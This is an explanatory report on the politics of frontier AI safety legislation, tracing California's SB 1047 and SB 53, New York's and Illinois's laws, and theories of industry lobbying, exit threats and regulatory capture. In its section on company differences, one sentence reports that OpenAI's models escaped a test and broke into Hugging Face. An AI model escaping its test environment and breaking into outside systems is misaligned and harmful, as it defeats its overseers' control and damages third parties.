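# How AI safety rules are enacted when a few fast-moving, internationally mobile companies resist them

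## The companies, the rules they face, and what they can move

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, legislators in several places have tried to impose binding safety rules on these companies. They are concerned about a small set of severe harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and developers losing control of their models. The European Union passed its law in 2024. The US Congress has not enacted one, but California enacted the first American law of this kind in September 2025, New York's governor signed another that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

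A handful of companies do nearly all frontier AI work. They release new models faster than most bills become law, and they could do much of that work elsewhere. Some of them have fought the rules, and in some places they have won.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

Five companies stand out for how much computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for each, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which many sources still call xAI.

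| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents, median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order at the top is unclear. Other ways of counting give longer lists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names twelve companies that have published a policy on severe risks from their models, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and much smaller firms such as Magic and Cohere. Publishing a policy does not bring a company under any law.

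The American state laws use two tests, a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. California, New York and Illinois all set it at 10^26 operations, a figure that goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order. The heavier duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. California's bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million until legislators raised it to meet opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

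Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that five to eight companies meet the two tests under California's rules, although the same analysis wrongly holds that no existing model reaches the compute threshold. National Law Review puts the number in Illinois at "only a handful". A firmer count is hard to get because developers rarely publish their training compute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, drew on Epoch AI's database in May 2026 and found three models above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Yet an earlier Epoch AI table puts GPT-4.5 below the line, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Claude Opus 4 above it, at 1.5 × 10^26, with a warning that the second figure is speculative. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's test scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor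 of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move either model across the line, so in practice the companies classify themselves.

The threshold is also quickly becoming easier to reach. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 such chips would need about a month to reach 10^26 operations, and OpenAI's whole estimated fleet of December 2025 would need less than two days, though no company gives its whole fleet to one training run. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test will then be the main limit on the number of companies covered.

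### The duties, from mildest to strictest

The mildest duty is to publish a safety framework, a document on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A law that requires a framework therefore makes an existing practice mandatory, while leaving most of the content to the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the five developers in the table had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

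Companies must also tell the authorities when something has gone wrong, within 15 days under California's law and 72 hours under New York's, or within 24 hours in either state if lives are in danger. Protection for whistleblowers, employees who report dangers or breaches of the law, adds a source of information that management does not control. CSIS found such protection in most of the frameworks it compared and describes it as cheap and effective.

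Outside audits are a bigger step because someone other than the developer judges whether it has followed its own framework. Illinois is the first state to require them every year. Legislators in California and New York included third-party checks in their bills but later removed them.

Liability makes a developer answerable in court for harm its model causes. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have created a new form of liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The strictest measure is the power to stop a release or shut a model down. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down fully, often called a kill switch. None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared includes this requirement. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill that Congress has not passed, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

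The enacted American laws therefore sit on the lower rungs, with Illinois a step above the others. CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirrored what the companies already did. If that is right, the number of laws passed is a poor measure of how much resistance lawmakers overcame, and the duties that survived in the text matter more.

Weak duties can be defended on their merits, apart from any industry pressure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how a legislature may entrench rules that do not work if it acts before it has enough evidence, but may leave the public exposed if it waits. California's law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Expertise is scarce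 enough that contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives the incident reports.

### What can move and what cannot

A company can easily move its headquarters, at least on paper, but doing so does little to free it from these rules. New York's law applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the location of the headquarters does not alone determine whether the law applies. Market-access rules like this one bind a company because it sells or operates in a place, wherever it is based. Mondaq reads all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are available to users in the state.

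Staff can move too, but there is little evidence on whether they would. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. Switzerland and Singapore now have the most per head, but the United States still has the most overall. A fall in arrivals does not show that many researchers are leaving, and nothing in these figures suggests that a whole laboratory could relocate and keep its staff.

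AI training is easier to move than the data centres that house it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A tenant can sign its next contract for a site in another state or country without moving its researchers. Chinese developers have already done this across borders, renting restricted American chips in data centres outside China until the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against the practice on November 16, 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It is harder to say how much training the American developers do abroad, because Epoch AI's estimates sort chips by user and not by country.

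Model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, are the most portable asset because they are a file. The limits on where they can go are legal and commercial. In June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

The developer also chooses when and where to launch a product. Several duties under the state laws, including the public report on each new model, fall due when the developer deploys the model, so a company can postpone them by withholding a model from the public while its own staff use it. California and New York partly close this gap by requiring the largest developers to submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

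A company that moves can't take its customers with it. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that answering them took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. To escape a market-access rule entirely, a company has to give up the customers in that market, which costs little in a small jurisdiction but a great deal in California or the European Union.

Chips and electricity also make it hard for the companies to move, for now. OpenAI's computing drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes, and a power supply of that size can't be moved. The chips can cross a border only with permission. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. A developer that moved its training out of California to avoid a state law would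 probably still depend on hardware controlled by the federal government. However, supply is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its quarterly shipments of TPU computing between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s, which is more than OpenAI's entire estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

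### Model time and legislative time

California legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September and signed a lighter successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The first duties under SB 53 began 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, on January 1, 2026. Over almost the same period, from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing grew about seventeenfold. When SB 1047 was introduced, the largest model in Epoch AI's table was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 operations. A year later, xAI released Grok 3, which used about nine times as many.

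The leading models change even faster. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, whose reported skill at finding software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider government review of models before release. By mid-November, seven months later, two other models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. New York's legislature approved its RAISE Act in June 2025 and the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, but the law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, nearly nineteen months after the vote.

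Slow debate explains only part of this. The Illinois legislature passed its bill in May 2026 and the governor signed it on July 6, which is quick. But National Law Review dates the main duties to January 2028, while The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* has the Illinois law taking effect at the start of 2027. If the later date is right, legislators gave the companies eighteen months after the signing before they must comply. In California that interval was three months, so the two sides can bargain over its length.

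### How companies resist, and how they differ

Opponents of these rules, in the industry and in Washington, have six main instruments.

- Lobbying: OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all worked against SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.
- Exit threats: a company states that it will leave a jurisdiction, or withhold products from it, if a rule passes.
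- Election spending, often through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.
- Lawsuits: Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue on Andreessen Horowitz's website that many state AI bills risk breaching the constitutional limit on burdening trade between states.
- Pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. A milder form, floor pre-emption, overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones standing.
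- Voluntary pledges in place of law: OpenAI asked California's governor to count its signature of a voluntary European code as compliance with the state's requirements.

The companies do not act as one bloc. Google and Meta can draw on the chips and revenue of very large parent companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips, in Anthropic's case partly from SpaceX, the parent of a rival. Their politics also differ. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, though it says it would prefer a federal framework. OpenAI opposed SB 53, then endorsed the stricter Illinois bill in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, after its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

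## Theories of why resistance wins and when it fails

Some theories from political science and economics explain why a few wealthy companies usually defeat or reshape rules, and others explain why such companies sometimes lose. Most grew out of studies of older industries such as railways, banks and cars, so they may not apply to AI. But each can be tested against the history of a real bill.

### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

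Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest often don't find it worthwhile to pay for pursuing it, because everyone in the group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others. A UC San Diego lecture on Olson lists three reasons why small groups suffer less from this problem: they cost less to organise, each contribution makes more difference, and each member gets a larger share of the benefit. One member may have so much at stake that it will pay for the whole campaign.

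Suppose a safety rule costs five companies $100 million each per year, and the lower risk is worth $20 a year to each of a state's 40 million residents. The rule is worth having, because the residents gain $800 million a year and the companies lose $500 million. Yet each company can sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars a year fighting it, while no resident has reason to spend more than $20 a year defending it, so if Olson is right, the companies should usually win.

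The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four kinds by how their costs and benefits are spread. DeLong (1982) describes them in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book.

| | Benefits concentrated on a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

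Stanford's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) includes spending on rivers and harbours, a classic case of client politics, and the closing of loopholes, which fits entrepreneurial politics. AI safety rules also fit entrepreneurial politics, because they burden a few developers and make everyone else slightly safer. The name refers to the political entrepreneur, a legislator or campaigner who takes up the cause of people who have not organised themselves. Wilson therefore leaves more room for success than Olson does. If he is right, a rule that passes against concentrated opposition should have an identifiable backer who stood to gain from pushing it, and a rule without one should fail.

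DeLong reports the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows who will bear the costs of a rule and who will benefit. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because the cost of an audit depends on standards that nobody has written yet, and the benefit is avoiding a catastrophe that might never have happened anyway. Both sides can then argue about whether a rule's costs and benefits are concentrated or widely spread. A company that describes a safety bill as a burden on start-ups and consumers is trying to make concentrated costs look widely spread.

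The economist George Stigler went further and argued in 1971 that industries mostly acquire regulation for their own benefit. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, businesses want the state to use its power to coerce people to grant them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, they offer politicians money, jobs and help in winning votes. Most voters have little reason to learn about any of this. Later writers called the result regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

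Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that American states set stricter weight limits for lorries where railways ran shorter routes and so faced more competition from lorries. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long rail routes also tend to have fewer people, which makes heavy lorries less dangerous, so a regulator acting in the public interest might have set the same limits. They add that Congress passed consumer and environmental laws over industry's objections, which Stigler did not foresee. The economist Sam Peltzman later amended Stigler's theory to say that a regulator seeks support from every group, so the industry gets much of what it wants but not everything.

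Stigler's theory implies that an AI rule backed by large developers should hurt their smaller rivals. The American state laws fit this poorly, since their heavier duties don't apply to smaller developers. *The politics of regulation* (van der Heijden, 2021) distinguishes "strong" capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from "weak" capture, in which private interests compromise a rule that still does some good. A company's influence over the text of a law therefore doesn't show that the law is worthless.

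### Exit and structural power

Companies can also leave, or say they might. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) distinguished two responses to discontent with an organisation: voice (complaining from inside) and exit (taking one's business elsewhere). Exit became a force in European politics when commerce and finance expanded in the 17th and 18th centuries, because money, company shares and ships, unlike land, could cross a border. Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed this as a restraint on arbitrary rule and taxation, and Hirschman saw similar hopes and fears about the multinational corporations of his time.

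Hirschman noticed that in societies where people could easily walk away from a dispute, they put little effort into settling it politically. This suggests a rough test for companies. One that spends heavily on lobbying and elections in a jurisdiction probably finds it expensive to leave, though a believable threat to leave also makes lobbying more effective. Hirschman later conceded that he had treated exit as generally costless in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an assumption that fits a shopper changing brands better than a company with data centres.

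In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials avoid measures that might discourage investment because they depend on businesses to invest and hire, and voters blame them when the economy is weak. Officials often do this before any lobbyist calls, so a company may not need to threaten anything. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business, and political scientists now also call it structural power. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates it with Elon Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

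Structural power varies from company to company. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes it as mutual dependence, drawing on research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan. Irish governments of every party have accommodated American technology companies, and those companies rely on Ireland's tax policy and its support in European negotiations. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government made deals with German carmakers because they mattered to its plan for growth, while it imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, which did not matter to that plan.

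On this view, an AI company should win the most concessions from a government that has staked its economic plans on AI. It should win fewer where it employs nobody, or where it needs the government's permission for chips and electricity as much as the government needs its investment.

### The cost of leaving

Whether a company would really leave depends on what it must give up to escape the rule. In a hypothetical example, a safety rule costs a developer $40 million a year, or $200 million over five years. Moving its model training and the necessary staff to another state would cost $150 million. The developer earns $600 million a year from customers in a large market and $25 million from customers in a small one.

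| Type of rule | Saved by leaving, over five years | Lost by leaving, over five years | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies where the model is built | $200 million | $150 million in moving costs | Leave |
| Market-access rule, large market | $200 million | $3,000 million in profit | Comply |
| Market-access rule, small market | $200 million | $125 million in profit | Leave |

When a rule applies based on where a company builds its models, the company will move if that costs less than complying. It can escape a rule on access to a market only by giving up its customers there, which makes sense only if compliance costs more than the profit from that market. In the large market, compliance would have to become fifteen times as expensive before withdrawal made sense.

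The small market could lose the developer because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A safety framework costs about as much to write for one million customers as for forty million. But if a larger market already requires the same framework, complying in the small market might add only $10 million over the five years, and the developer would stay. A law in one market therefore makes companies less likely to leave other markets with similar laws, which gives them the most reason to fight the first one.

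A growing company may earn little in a market today but expect much more later, so the profit it would give up by leaving includes those future earnings. Only the company knows its own costs, so an exit threat can work even if it is a bluff. Legislators can best check the threat by looking at what the company did when another jurisdiction of similar size passed a similar rule.

Partial exit, such as delaying a product, is cheaper than leaving the market. Suppose a new model accounts for $120 million of the $600 million that a developer earns each year in a large market. Holding the model back for three months costs $30 million. If the delay persuades legislators to halve the cost of the rule, the company saves $20 million a year and recovers its loss in 18 months. It can also end the delay at any time. Threats to delay a product are therefore more believable than threats to abandon a large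 market, and companies can be expected to carry them out more often. They work less well when a rival launches on time and takes the customers.

Once a company has decided to stay, it may apply the strict rule everywhere. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car exhaust standards. Carmakers would not give up the California market, so they built cars to meet its standards, and other governments then found it easier to raise their own. In Vogel's account, German carmakers that already met American standards came to favour stricter ones in Europe. The effect is stronger for rules on the product itself than for rules on how it is made, because a company can move its factory and keep its customers.

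The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She set five conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to spread through the market alone:

- Market size: the market is too valuable for companies to abandon.
- Regulatory capacity: the authorities have the expertise and powers to enforce their rules.
- Stringent standards: the jurisdiction is willing to set stricter rules than others.
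- Inelastic targets: the rules attach to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and not to something that can, such as capital.
- Non-divisibility: for legal, technical or economic reasons, companies find it impractical to run one version of a product or process for the strict market and another for everyone else.

If the last condition fails, the rule can still bind the company inside the market, but it changes little elsewhere. Training a separate model for each jurisdiction would be expensive, but withholding a model or switching off a feature in one country is much easier, so AI may meet the condition for some duties and not others.

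### Public attention

In the theories discussed so far, voters are mostly inattentive. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, studied what happens when they start to pay attention. He defines an issue's salience as its importance to the average voter relative to other political issues (quoted in *Quiet politics*, 2011). When salience is low, companies win because they lobby skillfully and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. Culpepper (2010) sums up his finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*: "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

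A bill should therefore do better when voters care about its subject, even if the companies and their budgets stay the same. A test of this has to measure concern about that specific subject, because voters who worry about AI and jobs don't necessarily support incident reports on catastrophic risk.

Business can also win in public when it is united. Culpepper's later article describes a Swiss campaign against an inheritance tax in which business associations convinced much of the press that the tax would destroy small firms. On executive pay and immigration, though, Swiss voters rejected the position of an equally united business community. Low salience can also help other insiders. Danish unions have gained from quiet negotiation, and a small group of trusted safety experts might too.

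Disasters and scandals make an issue salient most quickly. John Kingdon, who studied agenda-setting in Washington, argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a policy passes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood come together. He called such a moment a policy window and stressed that it soon closes. Laws passed just after a shock should therefore mostly be ones that somebody had already drafted.

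In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined focusing events, which are sudden, rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of it, and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. He found that their effect depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use them. Without such groups, a frightening incident may produce headlines and hearings but no law.

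Crises and scandals can also pass without producing new rules. After one American disaster, an official report described a "national failure" at every level of the community. *Conclusions* (2008), a chapter on the politics of crises, notes that this wording probably relieved individuals who might otherwise have been blamed. When everyone is responsible, it is harder to say which rule would have prevented the harm. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Culpepper compares scandals to earthquakes that release pressure built up over time. But the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, which discusses the book he wrote with Taeku Lee, says public concern has a mixed record of leading to policy change, especially in the United States.

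### Blame and past promises

Companies have a psychological advantage when they argue against a new rule. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, about twice as heavily in some of their experiments. People usually judge losses against how things stand now. A new rule threatens visible losses, such as jobs or a technical lead, while its benefit is a harm that doesn't occur. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters punish losses more than they reward gains.

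Advocates who use status quo framing present the absence of a rule as the dangerous option, to make opponents defend inaction. They describe present safety as something the public will lose as models become more capable. They also try to put opponents on record, so that a legislator who blocks a bill can expect to be held responsible for the next accident.

Wilson's work shows that regulators' behavior depends heavily on which failures people can see. According to DeLong, Wilson observed that officials at the US Food and Drug Administration fear approving a harmful drug far more than delaying a useful one. Patients who died waiting for a drug are hard to identify, so nobody blames the agency for their deaths. Aviation regulators, by contrast, feared the bankruptcy of a major airline more than high fares.

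Status quo framing should therefore work best when the public can trace a harm to the lack of a specific rule. It should fail when that harm remains hypothetical but the rule's downside is specific and local, such as when a company says it will close its local office. Opponents can use the same technique, for example by warning that a country that restricts AI development will fall behind its rivals.

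Supporters of a rule can also put pressure on its opponents by citing their past promises. *The Community Trap* (2001), by the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig, develops this idea to explain why the European Union admitted countries from Central and Eastern Europe. Several member states expected to lose money or influence and could have refused, but they had spent decades promising a Europe open to all liberal democracies. Supporters of enlargement quoted those promises, and the reluctant governments could not openly reject the candidates without looking dishonest. Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment, and it can work without anyone changing their mind.

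A public commitment on AI should work the same way. A government that has promised a bill will find it awkward to oppose one, and a company that has promised to publish a safety framework will find it awkward to oppose a law requiring it to do so. Entrapment affects whether a party agrees more than what it agrees to, so the party will probably accept the law in principle and then argue at length over definitions and dates. Entrapment should fail when the promise was vague, when a new government can disown it, or when keeping it would hurt the party more than the embarrassment of breaking it.

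### Companies that gain from a rule

Some businesses want regulation. Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), argued that rules which serve the public need open institutions in which outsiders can be heard, and a broad coalition demanding change. Such coalitions often include companies. A company that already meets a standard has a simple reason to join: it wants its rivals to bear the same cost. If one developer voluntarily spends $40 million a year on safety and its competitor spends nothing, a law requiring that spending costs the first developer nothing extra and removes the competitor's advantage. (These figures are invented too.)

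A company that already follows certain safety practices is likely to support a bill that requires only those practices and to resist anything stricter. That would help explain why, as CSIS found, the AI bills that became law largely mirrored what the companies already did. Where no company complies yet, none has this reason to support a bill. A company that does comply also has less reason to support a mild law if it fears that a stricter one will follow.

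Allies can lobby for the same rule without sharing a motive. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Political Entrepreneurs* describes such alliances between profiteers and moralists, named after the two groups that supported bans on alcohol. The moralists provide respectable arguments, and the profiteers have a financial reason to keep lobbying.

A rule can also create its own business supporters. Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal use the term regulatory intermediary for a body that stands between the regulator and its target, such as an auditor or certifier. As van der Heijden summarises it, governments give tasks to intermediaries in the hope of gaining skills and expertise they lack themselves. An inference from Wilson's table is that a law requiring audits also gives auditors a concentrated benefit, so developers then face an organised opponent with money at stake.

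*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme of this sort for AI. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Lindblom had suggested a similar trade on a larger scale. By McNaugher's account, Lindblom thought governments could overcome the "business veto" by guaranteeing companies' profits in return for more control, as they already did with defence contractors.

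Both proposals reduce resistance by offering companies something in return for cooperation, and the public has to decide whether the exchange is fair. If developers choose and pay the intermediaries, an auditor may go easy on them to keep their business. Ball includes safeguards against auditors competing to be lenient. Any rule that needs a company to carry it out also gives that company some power to stall it. If too few auditors are qualified or willing to do the work, an audit requirement has no practical effect.

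### A race against the industry's growth

*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes AI regulation as a race between policymakers who are learning about the technology and an industry that is gaining political power. The argument, made without equations, assumes that the policymaker wants to serve the public but does not yet know which rules are best. She learns mainly by watching people use the technology, so she learns faster as the industry grows. Growth also gives the industry more power to block rules it dislikes, so she may be unable to enact the best rules by the time she knows what they are.

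Callander names four sources of this power:

- Numbers: how many votes lie within the industry and the businesses connected to it.
- Message: how sympathetic the public is to the industry.
- Money.
- Coverage: whether the votes are in places that matter under the electoral system.

A company can be strong in the market but weak on some of these. A developer with a few thousand employees in one city has money but little coverage. The cryptocurrency industry shows how far money alone can go. Callander notes that it became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

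If growth steadily strengthened the industry, early bills should succeed more easily than later ones. The record on AI is mixed. SB 1047 failed, but Illinois later required audits, when the developers were much larger. One possible reason, based on Callander's own list, is that growth can lose an industry public sympathy even as it brings in money. He does not estimate how quickly market strength turns into political strength, so the theory can't be used to predict when an industry becomes too strong to regulate.

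He offers two remedies. The first is to shield decisions from political pressure by giving an independent agency authority over AI early, preferably a new agency, although the industry might capture that too. The second is to keep the sources of political power in separate companies. For instance, the part of the industry with the most money could be separated from the part with many jobs and a popular message. In the best case, the companies would then compete politically as well as commercially, and would reveal what they know about the technology as they lobby against each other.

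Callander also reports work with Hongyi Li which found that market competition makes it harder for a policymaker to get information about harms from the companies. This is in some tension with the hope that political rivalry will bring that information out.

### Why concentration cuts both ways

Frontier AI is already concentrated in a few companies, which Olson's theory treats as a strength for them. Five companies can agree on a position in one meeting, and any of them can afford a campaign alone. But small numbers also help the regulator because, as Ball points out, the government can observe a few frontier developers without a large increase in its capacity.

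Resistance by a small group of companies is also easily weakened if one of them supports the rule. If each of five companies independently had a one-in-five chance of supporting a bill, the chance that at least one would do so is 67 per cent. With fifty companies, at least one supporter would be almost certain, but it would represent only a fiftieth of the industry and few people would notice. When one of five leading developers says that it can live with a rule, the others can no longer claim that the industry is united or that compliance is impossible. Legislators also gain an expert witness who can answer the technical objections.

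Defection has less effect when the remaining companies can do enough damage by leaving, or when the defector is too small to represent the industry. Defection may also result from the industry's political defeat rather than cause it. Culpepper describes Scott James's research on British banking reform after the financial crisis. Once the large banks saw that David Cameron's government was going to impose structural changes, they stopped defending their common interests and each fought for terms that suited its own business. A company that endorses a bill once it looks likely to pass may therefore have done little to help it pass, and may mainly be trying to shape the details. Assessing an endorsement's influence requires knowing when the company gave it and what it asked for in return.

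## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and signed law of 2025

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who has since won election to Congress, wrote both of California's main frontier AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The two bills come close to a controlled comparison because the state, author and governor were the same and the companies were largely the same. Several other things changed in between, so comparing the bills can rule out some explanations for the different outcomes but can't prove one.

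### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It was a market-access rule, because Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that it covered any company doing business in California. It would also have covered third parties that spent $10 million or more modifying a covered model.

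The 2024 bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety and security protocol and build in a way to shut the model down fully, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The developer could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From January 2026, it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and show the full audit report to the Attorney General on request, according to LegiPlex's summary. An Assembly committee had proposed starting the audits in 2028, according to the California State Assembly, so this duty became stricter.

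The vetoed bill would also have let the Attorney General sue a developer if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would have placed duties on companies that supplied computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the scheme.

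The Senate passed the first version 32–1 in May 2024. Wiener weakened the bill several times as it moved through the legislature. The original text also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. Political pressure led to that clause's removal by the summer, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review. On August 15 Wiener removed the penalty of perjury, dropped a planned Frontier Model Division, and asked developers for "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some observers thought these changes weakened the bill but improved its chances.

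*California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) describes the August changes as a response to industry advice. The Assembly then passed the bill 48–16, and the Senate approved the amended text 30–9. Senate votes against the bill had risen from one to nine even though it had become milder, so the campaign against it had probably persuaded some senators whom the amendments did not win back.

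### Supporters, opponents and their arguments

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener six days after the August amendments. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and federal agencies have the expertise. It also argued that if states competed for the few available specialists, everyone's capacity would suffer. It said states could deal with issues such as deepfakes, bias in hiring and data centre construction.

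Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. He supported the bill's aim of safe development and did not criticise its audits, shutdown requirement or liability provisions. His case therefore depended on the federal government adopting rules. He pointed to President Biden's executive order, the voluntary commitments the White House had secured, and several bills in Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress still has not passed a frontier AI law.

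Anthropic viewed the bill more favourably. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom after the amendments that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to a report carried by TechYes. His statement helped Wiener but was not an endorsement.

The New Republic reported that Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also worked against the bill. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so it had the most to lose if developers were held responsible for modified copies of their models. Andreessen Horowitz had a different interest, because it invests in start-ups, many of which build on other companies' models.

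Several Democrats in Congress opposed their own party's bill, so a veto would not look like a simple favour to Silicon Valley. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener opposing it. Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's delegation encouraged Newsom to veto it, which OpenAI, in its letter, called a rare step. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and another Californian Democrat, Ro Khanna, in its own letter to the governor.

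Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, while the Stanford computer scientists Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Two former OpenAI researchers wrote a public letter criticising the company's opposition to the bill, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

Ng argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. The law treats most general-purpose tools this way. But punishing someone after a mass-casualty attack does not undo the attack, and the developer is better placed than anyone else to test a model before release.

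Open models posed a harder problem because a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them or shut down other people's copies. Critics feared that liability would stop developers from sharing models, which would hurt the researchers and small companies that rely on them. The final text partly met this objection by applying the shutdown duty only to models under the developer's direct control. But a developer would still have had to judge, before releasing the weights, what other people might do with them.

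Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, organised a letter in which more than 140 AI start-ups called the compute threshold arbitrary and warned that it might not capture the risks of future models. Opponents also said that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies and entrench the large ones. But hardly any start-up spends $100 million on training a single model, so the direct costs would have fallen on the largest developers. Start-ups' concern about losing access to open models was better founded.

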